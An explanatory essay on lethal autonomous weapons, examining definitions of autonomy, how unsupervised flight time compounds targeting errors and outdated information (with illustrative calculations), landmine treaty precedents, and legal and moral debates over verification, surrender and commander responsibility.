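Commentators disagree about the Zaporizhzhia drone even when they accept the same findings. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, treats it as fully autonomous. McAuliffe considers it only partly autonomous, because people picked the general target area and the software selected the final point to strike.

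The answer depends on what counts as the target. If the target was the petrol station, people chose it and the software only selected which part to hit, much as a missile aims for the engine room of a ship that a pilot has chosen. If the target was a propane tank, people chose a place and a type of object, and the software had to find a tank there.

Suppose the search drone's commander shrinks its search area from 100 square kilometres to a single farmyard. If she has seen a tank parked there and orders the drone to destroy that tank, she has chosen the target, regardless of how the drone finds it on arrival. If she only expects some armoured vehicle to be in the yard, the drone still chooses the target, because she has specified only a category. The smaller area leaves the drone far fewer candidates and limits the harm a wrong choice can do.

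So it matters whether the Russian operators had identified particular tanks or had sent the drone to a place where it might find some. The published accounts differ. The Insider reports that they directed it towards a specific petrol station, while Hindustan Times writes that they sent it to an area without designating a target. It would also help to know whether the drone would have attacked a propane tank in somebody's garden on the way, because if so, it was not limited to the station. The reported code listed types of object, which makes it more likely, but not certain, that the drone was autonomous.

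### Have autonomous weapons existed for decades, or do none exist?

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, a 2023 international law article, Heller argues that autonomous weapons are no longer science fiction. He cites the Phalanx as a defensive example, and Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh as places where such weapons have been used to attack. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) also reports that countries already use weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. But France in 2016 and Britain in 2017 said that autonomous weapons, as they defined them, did not exist.

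A French official and Heller could agree on everything the Phalanx gun does, from detecting a missile on its radar to firing its last shot, and still disagree about whether to call it autonomous. Further tests of the gun would not settle this, because they disagree about what the word means, and the official's meaning requires an ability that the gun's owners have never claimed it has. The same difference in meaning explains most of the disagreement between people who say autonomous weapons are decades old and people who say none exist.

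The wording can also be broadened. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published after the White House ordered its update, argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Such a change could increase the number of weapons counted as autonomous even if no new ones were built.

Other disagreements are about facts. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, written in spring 2026, reports CSIS's finding that no system on the Ukrainian battlefield independently found, selected and engaged targets. Heller defines "autonomous" in nearly the same way, so the definition can't explain the difference. CSIS's claim was about the weapons in use in one war, and new evidence could overturn it. If the Ukrainian analysis of the V2U is right, the finding was already out of date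 for Russian weapons when The Decoder repeated it, and if the investigators are right about Zaporizhzhia, it was certainly out of date by July.

Heller's examples show how easily the two kinds of dispute can be confused. He counts Russia's Lancet drone as an autonomous weapon used in Ukraine but describes it as engaging a preselected target, so at least in that use it doesn't meet the definition he quotes. In a footnote he concedes that it is unclear whether anyone has used the Lancet fully autonomously, since a person normally supervises its missions. Under the American definition, a weapon can be supervised and still count as autonomous, but not if a person chose its target beforehand.

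The facts about the Phalanx and the Harpy are clear enough, and people disagree mainly about what counts as autonomous. Agreeing on a definition would not settle the cases of the Kargu-2 in Libya and the experiment near Bakhmut, because the facts are uncertain. Such factual disputes are likely to last, since the decisive evidence is usually a setting or a piece of code inside a weapon that is destroyed when it detonates. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could read the drones' computers only because some of the drones failed to explode and nobody had encrypted the computers.

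## Why does it matter how long a weapon runs without supervision?

The search drone spends two hours over its box. Engineers could give it bigger fuel tanks so that it could stay for two days, with the same sensors, target profile and missiles. It would be an autonomous weapon either way, but over two days it would pass many more vehicles that it must not attack, and its commander's information would be much older when it fired its last missile. Any fault would also have longer to do damage. The length of time a weapon runs unsupervised is only one of the ways autonomy varies, but it greatly affects how dangerous the weapon is.

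### Why armies want weapons that can work alone

How long a weapon can run without supervision matters mainly because it may lose radio contact with its operator. A drone that needs approval for each strike can't attack once the enemy has jammed its link, and both sides in Ukraine jam heavily. Communication is difficult under water even without jamming. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that autonomy could also extend a weapon's reach in the Arctic, in areas too heavily defended for crewed aircraft, and perhaps in outer space.

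Some missions also involve a lot of waiting. According to Work, the United States developed a small loitering munition called LOCAAS after the 1991 Gulf War to find ballistic missile launchers whose crews hid, came out to fire and then drove off. A weapon already overhead has a much better chance of catching them. But when people have to do the waiting, it takes many of them. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite a study in which one uncrewed aircraft on continuous watch needed a rotating crew of 10 pilots, 10 sensor operators and 10 mission controllers, plus 80 people to process the data.

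An army might cut its link to a weapon on purpose so that hackers can't use it. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argues against this because malicious software can still get in during maintenance, and the army would then have no way to recall the weapon. He also doubts that jamming forces armies to give up human approval as often as people assume. Capable armed forces have jam-resistant radios that work over short distances, so a person in a nearby aircraft could approve the strikes. This works well for a rich air force, but it doesn't help much with a submarine or a small drone unit that has no aircraft nearby.

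Flying weapons vary widely in how long they can stay in the air. Scharre gives about four and a half minutes for the HARM, an American missile that homes in on radars, more than two and a half hours for the Harpy, and 8 to 24 hours for a hypothetical combat drone. His figures for the two real weapons come from sources published in 2009 and 2013, so they show how types of weapon differ but may not reflect what the latest versions can do.

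A flying weapon's endurance sets only an upper limit on how long it runs unsupervised. The actual time may be shorter because its users order a shorter search or an operator watches part of the flight. Enemy jamming can also turn a two-hour supervised flight into one that is unsupervised for nearly two hours.

### Mistakes add up

Suppose the search drone meets an average of five protected vehicles an hour, such as ambulances and civilian lorries, and has a 1 per cent chance of mistaking each one for an armoured vehicle. (These numbers, and those in the drone calculations below, are invented.) In two hours it meets about ten of them, and the chance that it makes at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent. In 48 hours it meets about 240, and that chance rises to about 91 per cent.

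The drone won't meet exactly ten vehicles in every two-hour flight. If they turn up at random and each mistake is independent of the others, mistakes happen at an average rate of 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 an hour, and the chance of at least one in T hours is

1 − exp(−0.05T)

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. This again gives about 10 per cent for 2 hours and 91 per cent for 48. The calculation assumes that the drone still has a missile left when it makes the mistake.

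Better software helps, but perhaps less than one would hope. If engineers cut the error rate to one in a thousand, the chance of a mistake in 48 hours is still 21 per cent, about twice the risk of the original two-hour flight. The error rate is also unlikely to stay the same for two days. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that the performance of target-recognition software drops quickly in bad weather and cluttered surroundings. A commander can wait for clear weather to launch a two-hour search, but a two-day search has to continue even if the weather turns bad.

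The formula can also overstate the danger. Suppose the only protected vehicles in the box are 20 lorries that never leave it, and whether the software mistakes a lorry for a target depends only on how the lorry looks. Passing over the same lorry again then adds no risk. The chance of a mistake levels off at 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent, however long the drone stays. It keeps rising only if new vehicles drive in or the old ones start to look different, for example when their engines warm up.

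The advantage of short flights is that, between them, people can look at what the drone hit, correct the profile and check whether the box is still a sensible place to search. If nothing changes between them, twenty-four two-hour flights carry the same 91 per cent chance of at least one mistake as one 48-hour flight.

### What the commander knew goes out of date

Before launch, the commander checked that no refugees were using the farm track. Suppose a fact like this changes at a rate of 0.05 an hour, so that there is roughly a 5 per cent chance that it stops being true in any given hour. The chance that it still holds after T hours is exp(−0.05T), which is about 90 per cent after 2 hours and 9 per cent after 48. It falls to half after about 14 hours. (These percentages mirror the ones for mistakes only because both examples use a rate of 0.05.)

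A commander usually relies on more than one fact. If she has checked three, and each changes independently at the same rate, the chance that all three are still true is 74 per cent after two hours and less than 0.1 per cent after 48.

The real rate might be close to zero in an empty desert and far above 0.05 in a town that people are fleeing. The ICRC gives no numbers, but says relevant changes become more likely, and larger, as the area grows, the operation lasts longer and events move faster. This is one reason the ICRC (2026) wants a treaty to limit how long autonomous weapons may operate.

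Assuming a constant rate of change is also a simplification, because many changes happen at set times. Lorries go to market in the morning, and a ceasefire may start at midnight. A commander can schedule a two-hour search between such events, but a 48-hour search includes two mornings and two midnights.

Information about a target's position goes out of date especially fast. Work describes an American anti-ship missile of the 1980s that, if it found no ship where it expected one, searched the area the ship could have reached since launch. That area grows with the square of the time. Fifteen minutes after someone sees a tank that can drive at 20 kilometres an hour, the tank may be anywhere within 5 kilometres of where it was seen, an area of about 79 square kilometres. After half an hour the area is about 314 square kilometres, three times the size of the drone's box, and it may contain many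 vehicles that nobody has checked.

Old information can cause a disastrous strike even if the software makes no mistake. If the two sides agree to a ceasefire twenty hours into the search, the drone may correctly identify a tank, destroy it and restart the fighting. Scharre worries that something similar could happen before a war begins. A country might send autonomous drones to patrol a disputed area during a crisis, and one might attack a target that would be legitimate in war but that no commander wanted to hit that day.

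### A fault continues until someone stops it

The error rate of 0.01 describes a drone that is working normally. Suppose instead that its heat sensor develops a fault at the start of the search, and it begins to attack about two lorries an hour. The number of wrong attacks is then the rate multiplied by the delay before someone stops the drone, up to the number of missiles it carries:

wrong attacks = the smaller of 2 × D and 4

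where D is the delay in hours. An operator who notices after half an hour limits the damage to one lorry. If nobody can stop the drone, it hits four lorries in two hours and then has nothing left to fire. Staying up for another 46 hours makes no difference. A drone with 40 smaller missiles would go on for 20 hours and hit 40 lorries.

The table brings the three calculations together. In the last column, the fault begins at the start of the unsupervised period and nobody stops the drone before the period ends.

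| Hours without supervision | Chance of at least one mistake when working normally | Chance that one checked fact still holds | Wrong attacks caused by the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 98% | 1 |
| 2 | 10% | 90% | 4 |
| 12 | 45% | 55% | 4 |
| 48 | 91% | 9% | 4 |

Scharre's account of operational risk is mostly about the damage in that last column. He says people keep control of an autonomous system by predicting how it will behave and by correcting it when it behaves differently. The risk depends on how likely a failure is and how much harm it does. He uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a system could do before anyone corrects it. For a weapon, this depends on its warhead, the type of target, how quickly it attacks, how much ammunition it has, how far it can travel, and how long it takes someone to intervene.

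To isolate the effect of autonomy, he compares four weapons that attack radars and supposes that all use the same sensor and software. He then supposes that the software starts to mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

A HARM can hit only what comes into its narrow view during a few minutes of flight, and its crew can stop firing more. A Harpy can search for hours, so it has longer to find and attack a wrong target. Its crew may not be able to recall those already in the air, though each can destroy only one target. If a drone searches as widely as a Harpy but needs approval before each shot, its controller has a chance to catch a mistake every time. Without that approval step, the drone can keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of missiles.

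The comparison is convincing because the software is the same in all four cases. It shows that a failure can do more harm when nobody has to approve the next shot. It doesn't show that autonomous weapons fail more often, and Scharre acknowledges that they might fail less often than weapons people control.

Supervision doesn't eliminate the delay either, because people need time to work out what has gone wrong. Scharre's example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, its indicator light failed, and the operators took two hours and twenty minutes to discover that the valve was open, although they were in the control room throughout. The drone's operator might similarly see a burning vehicle on her screen and take a while to realise that it was a lorry.

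### The same fault in a hundred drones

An army that buys one search drone will probably buy many, all with the same software. Suppose it sends out 100 of them, each with a 10 per cent chance of attacking something it shouldn't. If the mistakes are independent, about ten drones will make one, and very rarely will more than 20. Now suppose instead that there is a 10 per cent chance that all 100 drones share a flaw that makes them go wrong. There is then a 90 per cent chance that none goes wrong and a 10 per cent chance that all of them do, and with four missiles each they could make 400 wrong attacks. The average number of drones that go wrong is ten in both cases, so a safety report that gave only the average would not show the difference.

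Scharre thinks machines and people differ in an important way. One soldier may make a terrible mistake, but thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same one at the same time, as machines running the same software could. The contrast is a little too strong, since an army can teach all its soldiers the same bad habit. The Patriot crews in 2003, for example, had all learned to trust their software. Still, a crew can hear over the radio about an accident and become more careful, which drones out of contact can't do.

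If the 100 drones return every two hours, the army can discover the flaw and ground them all. If it launches them together for 48 hours, it may not discover the flaw until they have used up their missiles. An enemy who found a way to trigger the flaw would also have two days to exploit it.

A low error rate can also be misleading when a weapon has many encounters, because even rare errors add up. Scharre cites a Pentagon review of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which found that with 60 Patriot batteries in the field and 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft, the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If a weapon wrongly attacked friendly forces once in 10,000 encounters, two million encounters would produce 200 such attacks, though the Patriots actually attacked two friendly aircraft.

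Scharre argues that the number of aircraft shot down stayed low partly because people could halt the Patriot batteries. After one shot down a British Tornado, crews kept the batteries on standby. Nine days later, a false missile track appeared on a screen, probably because of electromagnetic interference. An operator switched a battery to "ready", not realising or not remembering that it would then fire because it was in automatic mode. Its missile hit an American F-18. Scharre thinks the cause of the second accident was too unusual to happen often, but that the conditions behind the first would probably have come up again, and that a Patriot nobody could stop might have shot down many more aircraft. He can't prove this, because no such Patriot existed. But crews did act after the first accident, and the second shows that a precaution like standby can fail if operators don't understand the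 machine's settings.

He bases his wider argument on the work of the sociologist Charles Perrow, who called accidents "normal" in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and so quickly that one failure sets off the next. Such accidents may be rare, but over enough years of use they will happen. A person who has to approve each shot slows the process down and keeps one failure from leading straight to another. Perrow's theory is better at explaining why testing can't remove all the risk than at predicting how much remains. Experts may disagree about the remaining risk. At NASA, estimates of the chance of losing a space shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers.

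Good organisation can make accidents much rarer, though. Between 1915 and 1963, the US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. It then introduced a strict safety programme, and by 2003 it had lost no submarines certified under that programme. Scharre doubts that every army with autonomous weapons could match this record. That seems right, particularly for cheap drones that a country at war is building by the thousand.

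### How a treaty limits the life of a mine

No one supervises a pressure mine after a soldier lays it and leaves, and it doesn't need fuel to keep working. The ICRC sees the rules on mines as a precedent for autonomous weapons in general. In 1907, states agreed that certain naval mines had to become harmless once their users lost control of them.

The United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II, sets much more exact limits on land mines. It has been in force since December 1998, and the United Nations listed 106 parties to it in 2025.

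The strictest limits apply to anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. No more than 10 per cent of the activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup called self-deactivation, in which an essential part, such as a battery, permanently runs out. With both mechanisms, no more than one mine in a thousand may still work after 120 days. If an army scatters 10,000 of these mines, up to 1,000 may remain after 30 days, but no more than ten may still work after 120 days.

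Anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand have to meet the same limits, with a few exceptions. The treaty's main exception allows mines without a time limit inside a marked and fenced area that soldiers monitor, provided the army clears them before it leaves. But if enemy action forces the army out, it no longer has to maintain the fence or monitor the area, and civilians may return while the mines are still live.

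The treaty's rules for scattered anti-vehicle mines are weaker. It requires both mechanisms in these mines only "to the extent feasible", although UNODA's plain-language summary, *CCW Amended Protocol II*, says that all mines delivered by aircraft, artillery or missiles must have both. The treaty doesn't cover anti-ship mines.

The treaty's way of setting limits would work well for search drones, because it specifies a failure rate that engineers can test and requires a backup that works even if the main mechanism breaks. The 30 and 120 days themselves shouldn't be copied, since a mine threatens only whoever comes close to it, while the search drone can attack anything in 100 square kilometres. On the drone, a timer could lock the launcher after two hours, and a separate battery that powers the launcher could run flat after three. If a software fault stopped the timer, the drone would be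 dangerous for one extra hour. The ICRC recommends a similar pair of mechanisms for autonomous weapons that their users can't deactivate, in wording very close to the treaty's rule on anti-vehicle mines.

Time limits also don't prevent harm while a weapon is active. A mine can kill a child on its third day without exceeding its time limit. Many states decided that restrictions on anti-personnel mines were not enough and went on to ban them completely.

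### Supervisors make mistakes too

Supervision often doesn't work, though everything above assumes it does. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that people's alertness can fall after as little as 30 minutes of watching a machine, even before automation bias makes them trust it too much.

Work argues that requiring supervision at all times would be neither realistic nor desirable. He gives the example of an American bomb that flies to a group of armoured vehicles and releases 40 small munitions, each of which picks a vehicle and attacks it within seconds. If a person had to be able to stop each munition, the bomb would need 40 operators, none of whom would have time to intervene. Work also fears that commanders would use unguided weapons to avoid the requirement, which would kill more civilians.

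He is right about that bomb, because a person has already chosen the group of vehicles and almost nothing can change in the few seconds before the munitions attack. Supervision also adds little if the software recognises a certain kind of target better than people do and the operator has no other information.

The argument is much weaker for the 48-hour drone, because even a mediocre supervisor can stop it after its first mistake. Suppose its operator catches only half of the wrong attacks before they happen. The chance of at least one in 48 hours drops only from 91 per cent to 70 per cent. But if she also grounds the drone as soon as it hits a lorry by mistake, it makes about 0.7 wrong attacks on average in that time, compared with about 2.3 if nobody is watching and it can fire all four missiles. This assumes that she recognises the first mistake before the drone makes another, which is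 reasonable for a drone that fires every few hours but not for a gun that fires many times a minute.

### A machine doesn't need to fire first

A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car speeding towards her may shoot because waiting to find out who is inside could get her killed. An army can accept losing a drone, so it could program the search drone to hold its fire when in doubt, even if the vehicle below is shooting at it. The drone also would not become more frightened or tired over two days alone.

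Whether this makes the drone safer depends on what the army tells it to do. Scharre describes three settings for a weapon that has lost contact. A "fail-safe" weapon attacks only targets that people approved beforehand, and defends itself only by jamming or other non-lethal means. A "fail-dangerous" weapon may also use limited lethal force to defend itself, and a "fail-deadly" one may look for new targets as well. The argument about self-preservation supports the first setting. But Scharre thinks limited self-defence may be justified in some cases, and the more an aircraft costs, the more its owner will want it to shoot back.

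Waiting must also give the drone better information if it is to reduce mistakes. Suppose the drone must look at each vehicle twice and fires only if both looks match the profile. If each look had an independent 1 per cent chance of mistaking a lorry for a target, the chance of both looks being wrong would be 1 in 10,000, and the chance of any mistake in 48 hours would fall from 91 per cent to about 2 per cent. In practice the same camera will often misidentify the same lorry both times, so the improvement would be smaller. A second look from another angle, or with a different sensor, would help more. Even with time to wait, the drone can still misidentify a vehicle, or attack during a ceasefire because it has received no notice of one.

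### Long searches that do little harm

A weapon's danger depends on where it operates as well as how long it runs. If the search drone flew over land so empty that it met only one protected vehicle every ten hours, the chance of a mistake in 48 hours would be about 5 per cent, half the risk of the original two-hour flight over a busy area. Limits on area and target type can therefore prevent more mistakes than limits on flight time, as long as the drone remains in an area that civilians don't enter.

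Limiting the ammunition would stop a drone from repeating a mistake, but it wouldn't make the first mistake less likely. With one missile instead of four, the drone in the busy area would still have a 91 per cent chance of a wrong attack in 48 hours, because the first mistake needs only one missile. The limit would help much less if the army replaced each four-missile drone with four single-missile ones.

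CAPTOR, an American sea mine that entered service in 1979, could be left alone with little risk. Anchored in deep water, it listened for submarines and released a torpedo when it detected a hostile one. It did not attack ships on the surface, there were no civilian objects at the depths it searched, and its users told friendly submarines which areas to avoid. Work considers the risk of an unintended attack extremely low. But safety depended on those warnings, and the mine could not detect that a war had ended.

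The ICRC reports that militaries use most autonomous weapons in favourable conditions. Civilians are absent or kept out, the targets are objects such as missiles and radars, many of the weapons don't move, and a person supervises almost all of them. A good safety record in those conditions is therefore weak evidence that a drone could safely fly unsupervised over farmland for two days.

The Pentagon had to make almost exactly that judgement about LOCAAS, which could search about 160 square kilometres and attacked only targets whose signatures were in its library. LOCAAS passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. According to Work, Pentagon leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, particularly if the weapon searched a larger area or for longer. A data link would have let an operator intervene, but it would have cost more and given the enemy something to attack.

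## How long does a commander's judgement hold after the weapon is launched?

If an officer launches the 48-hour version of the search drone at noon on Monday and then loses contact with it, she has made her last judgement about its targets, but the drone may fire its last missile on Wednesday morning. Lawyers disagree about whether her judgement on Monday can cover that strike.

The central rule, Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to take every feasible step to check that its targets are military objectives. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Attackers also have to call off or suspend an attack once they can see that the target isn't a military one or that civilians would suffer excessive harm. A pilot circling over a tank can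 check the target and call off the attack. The search drone's commander has no particular tank to check at launch, and she can't cancel the attack once the drone is out of contact.

Suppose she learns on Tuesday evening that refugees are using the farm track. She now knows that the next strike may be unlawful, but she can't stop it. Article 57 requires only feasible precautions, so she might argue that she complied by doing nothing. But the ICRC says that using an autonomous weapon can't justify omitting a precaution that another weapon would have made feasible, so if a piloted drone could have done the job, the law may have required her to send that instead. This seems right, because otherwise an army could reduce its duties by buying weapons that it can't recall.

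### Judging every possible strike before launch

The ICRC holds that only people can determine whether an attack is lawful. An autonomous weapon acts without people after activation, so they must decide this before activating it. In its view, each strike is a separate attack that begins at activation, much as several rules in the treaty on landmines apply from the moment a soldier lays the mine. A missile fired on Wednesday morning would therefore belong to an attack that began on Monday. Before launch, the commander must be satisfied that every strike the drone might make would be lawful, anywhere in the box and at any time in the 48 hours, allowing for changes she could reasonably foresee.

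She can do this more easily for some targets than for others. The law treats an object as a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A tank contributes by its nature, whereas a bus contributes by its use, and only while it is carrying troops. If the drone were searching for lorries that the enemy had borrowed from farmers, the commander could correctly judge a lorry to be a military objective on Monday, but that judgement would be wrong by Tuesday if the lorry had returned to farm work.

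The ICRC wants a treaty that would keep autonomous weapons within conditions where such a judgement is possible. States could use them only against objects that are military objectives by nature, and only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. The treaty would limit the area, duration and scale of each operation, and require effective supervision and a way to intervene. It would ban weapons that target people and weapons whose effects their users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The search drone meets the limit on targets because it targets armoured vehicles, but its use would no longer meet the rule about civilians once a civilian lorry drove into the box.

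In August 2026, the ICRC complained that the expert group's draft did not ban targeting people and no longer restricted targets to military objectives by nature. It proposed wording to add both rules.

### Sari's four elements of verification

Sari argues that activation is the wrong moment for most of these duties. Article 57 refers to the objectives that people are about to attack, not to a class of objectives. Agreeing that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives doesn't establish whether the object in front of a sensor is a launcher or a lorry. He finds the same reading in court cases and military manuals. In the *Strugar* case, about the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik, the judges asked whether credible intelligence supported treating the specific target as military, and found none. The Danish and Norwegian manuals require an army to keep reassessing a target until the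 attack, even after putting it on an approved list.

He divides verification into four elements. People gather information, assess how reliable it is, decide whether the law allows an attack on that kind of thing (legal characterisation), and confirm that the object they are about to hit is the one they judged (individuation). The table applies his scheme to the search drone's strike on the farm track.

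| Element | What it involves here | Who performs it |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | intelligence about the box, then sensor readings of the vehicle | people before launch, the drone afterwards |
| Assessing reliability | judging whether the readings fit the profile closely enough | people set the standard, the drone applies it |
| Legal characterisation | deciding that enemy armoured vehicles are military objectives | people, before launch |
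| Individuation | confirming that this vehicle is one of them | the drone |

Nobody can carry out the last element on Monday, because the drone hasn't found a vehicle yet. Sari concludes that verification can't be complete at activation and that the duty continues until the drone has classified the vehicle it is about to hit.

Some weapons can do this more easily than others. The Harpy's task is fairly easy because it recognises a hostile radar by its emissions, the feature that defines the category, and breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. Sari compares it with a hypothetical weapon modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb with automatic target recognition. This weapon would search for several kinds of target, rank those it found and track its choice until impact. It would recognise targets by features it had learned from data, so the quality of the verification would depend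 on how closely those features matched the legal category. The search drone has the same problem because it uses heat and outline as proxies for "armoured vehicle".

A weapon that meets the required standard of certainty at launch can also fall below it later. Countries disagree about how sure an attacker must be. Norway allows an attack only if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain ask for reasonable certainty. Suppose the drone's software recognises all five armoured vehicles in the box but also mistakes one lorry in ten for one, and the drone is equally likely to come upon any vehicle. With 15 lorries in the box on Monday, a match is correct about 77 per cent of the time (5 ÷ 6.5), which meets the Norwegian standard. If a market brings the total to 100 lorries on Tuesday, a match is correct only 33 per cent of the time (5 ÷ 15) and the software no longer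 meets that standard.

Sari's argument also applies to proportionality. The commander can't weigh the harm to civilians against the military advantage until there is a target, because the harm depends on whether the tank is in an empty field or beside a school. He gives three ways to deal with this. The drone could send its pictures to a person, which takes time and needs a communications link. It could make the assessment itself, which he thinks is beyond current AI. Or its makers could program it to break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians or their property. For example, they could program the search drone not to fire within 300 metres of any building, but it would then leave a great many tanks alone.

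### Can a judgement about the whole box cover one vehicle?

Sari thinks the ICRC cannot consistently say both that people must make the legal assessments and that some autonomous weapons are lawful. If only a person may classify the particular vehicle a weapon strikes, and no person does so before the strike, then every autonomous weapon is unlawful. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC and most states do not.

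Sari would instead drop the claim that only people may make legal assessments. Article 57 places the duty on those who plan or decide upon an attack, but it doesn't specify what tools they may use. In some circumstances he would let a machine perform all four elements, if it is reliable enough and the military benefit of relying on it outweighs the likely humanitarian harm. But he adds that if people could feasibly do the checking with more confidence than the machine, they generally have to do it.

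A commander can sometimes escape Sari's dilemma. Suppose she knows that the only vehicles in a sealed-off stretch of desert are enemy tanks. She doesn't know which one the drone will find first, but she has already judged all of them, so she has judged that one too. The ICRC's limits on area, duration and civilians describe roughly this kind of place. Sari himself notes that these are the conditions under which anyone could realistically make an assessment in advance.

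Over farmland, where lorries come and go for two days, no such judgement is possible and Sari's argument applies fully, but the ICRC wouldn't let the drone fly there anyway. Sari and the ICRC disagree about a drone with excellent software in a place that nobody has sealed off. The ICRC would forbid it, whereas Sari's answer would depend on how good the software is.

Sari's approach is more flexible, and it will look more attractive as recognition improves. But Sari also requires attackers to gather information about the wider military situation, and a drone out of contact can't learn that a ceasefire has started or that the enemy has handed its vehicles to an aid agency. The commander's own knowledge of such things quickly goes out of date, so even Sari's approach seems to require some limit on how long the drone may search alone.

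### Fixing instructions in advance

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes an "advance control directive" modelled on the advance care directive, which tells doctors what treatment to give if a patient can no longer decide. Before an operation, people with the authority to do so would set out what an autonomous system may do, after consulting experts and without the pressure of a battle.

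Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, wants such directives for machines that act much faster or slower than people can follow. Someone watching an underwater drone cross an ocean at a few knots will soon stop paying attention. She suggests running slow missions at high speed in a simulator, so that commanders can see and judge days of choices in one sitting. For the 48-hour search drone, an officer might watch two simulated days in half an hour, notice that the drone keeps returning to a busy crossroads, and exclude the crossroads before signing.

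This would clearly improve on a target profile and a map, and it would leave a record of what people had considered. But Devitt offers a method rather than a list of legal requirements, and leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for it to work.

The medical comparison has limits too. A patient mostly accepts risks to herself, while the commander's directive puts other people at risk. The patient's doctor can also notice that her directive doesn't fit what has happened and ask her family what she would have wanted, but a search drone that is out of contact can't consult anyone.

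In a related proposal, *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues argue that mission command is a better model for advanced military robots than "meaningful human control", which they associate with micromanagement and fairly simple machines. Under mission command, which goes back to the Prussian army, a commander explains the purpose of an operation, the result she wants and the risks she will accept, then lets her subordinates decide how to achieve that result.

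Mission command works with people because a lieutenant who knows the purpose of an attack can call it off when that purpose no longer applies. If the search drone only matches heat and outline, it can't use an explanation of the purpose. A drone running a language model might be able to, but its commander would then have to trust its interpretation of the purpose as well as its target recognition. Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "yes and no" when they ask whether machines can meet several of the principles of mission command.

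The ICRC says that instructions issued before an attack are not sufficient precautions on their own, because the duty to cancel or suspend an attack continues. Such instructions can still be useful, but a commander who issues them must also stay informed.

### A surrender on the second day

Suppose a tank crew decides to surrender thirty hours into the drone's flight. They stop in a field, turn the turret to the rear, climb out and stand beside the tank with their hands raised. The law forbids attacks on combatants who are surrendering. The drone fires anyway, because its sensors detect a hot engine, a hull and a turret.

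A good directive could have prevented this. The commander couldn't know on Monday that this crew would surrender, but she could foresee that some crew might. If the drone's camera could reliably detect people, she could have ordered it to hold its fire whenever anyone was standing near a vehicle. The rule would also spare crews who had climbed out to smoke or mend a track, and the enemy might learn to exploit it. An army that can do without a few shots could accept these drawbacks.

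The rule works because it doesn't require the drone to recognise a surrender, which according to the ICRC is very difficult for a machine. A soldier laying down a rifle and a soldier about to raise one may look much alike to a sensor. Even states disagree about the white flag, which some regard as a sign of surrender and others as an offer to talk. A drone that targets vehicles can leave the doubtful cases alone, but a weapon that targeted people and spared everyone whose posture was ambiguous would have few targets left. This supports the ICRC's proposal to treat weapons against people more strictly than those against objects.

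The surrender might instead happen by radio. At six o'clock the enemy commander surrenders the whole brigade, and the officers on both sides agree that the crews will wait in their tanks until someone collects them. The crews keep the engines running because it is cold, so the tanks look exactly as they did an hour earlier. The commander who launched the drone could have written "stop if the brigade surrenders" into her directive, but the drone would have no way to detect the surrender.

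Explaining her intent wouldn't help either. Even soldiers who understood it might attack the same tanks by mistake if they had no radio, although the crews could shout or wave to them. A working link or an earlier end to the search would save the crews. Devitt gives the example of the Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance boat that people take over remotely when it needs human oversight, for instance to avoid a collision. This lets people make the judgement at the right time, but only while they can connect to the boat.

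### Who answers for the strike?

Sparrow worried in 2007 that it might not be fair to hold anyone responsible for what a highly autonomous weapon did. He considered the reply that the commander accepts the risk of mistakes when she sends the weapon out, as an artillery officer accepts that a shell may go astray. He thought holding her responsible became less fair the more the weapon chose its own targets, because her orders no longer determined whom it killed.

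The reply is stronger for the search drone than for the machines Sparrow imagined, since the drone has no goals of its own. It is also the official US position. According to the Lieber Institute, the United States maintains that commanders and operators remain accountable, along with those who design or approve the weapon. The expert group's June 2026 draft, which Sari quotes, likewise ruled out transferring responsibility to machines.

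But naming a responsible person doesn't make it fair to blame her for everything that follows. Devitt says that people are usually held morally responsible only if they are free to decide, know enough, are capable of making the decision, and can reasonably foresee its consequences. An officer meets all four conditions if she sends a weapon that targets a crude heat profile over a busy road for two hours and it hits a lorry. The officer whose drone hits the surrendered brigade on Tuesday evening couldn't have foreseen the surrender, so she doesn't meet the last condition.

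The commander could still have foreseen that something important might change in two days. We can then blame her for sending out a weapon for 48 hours with no way to recall it, rather than for the particular strike. This is a good answer when the launch was reckless. A legal time limit would make it easier to apply, because an investigator could compare the flight time with the limit instead of arguing about what she should have expected.

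It works less well if the launch was reasonable. Perhaps the front had not moved for months, civilians had left the area, and nobody was discussing a surrender. Then she did nothing wrong by launching the drone on Monday, even though it killed legally protected people on Tuesday. Ordinary weapons can cause deaths like this too, as when a child runs into the street after a gunner has fired a lawful shot. But a shell is in the air for seconds or minutes, while the drone flies for two days. The longer it searches, the more likely it is that any harm it does will result from events nobody could reasonably have predicted.

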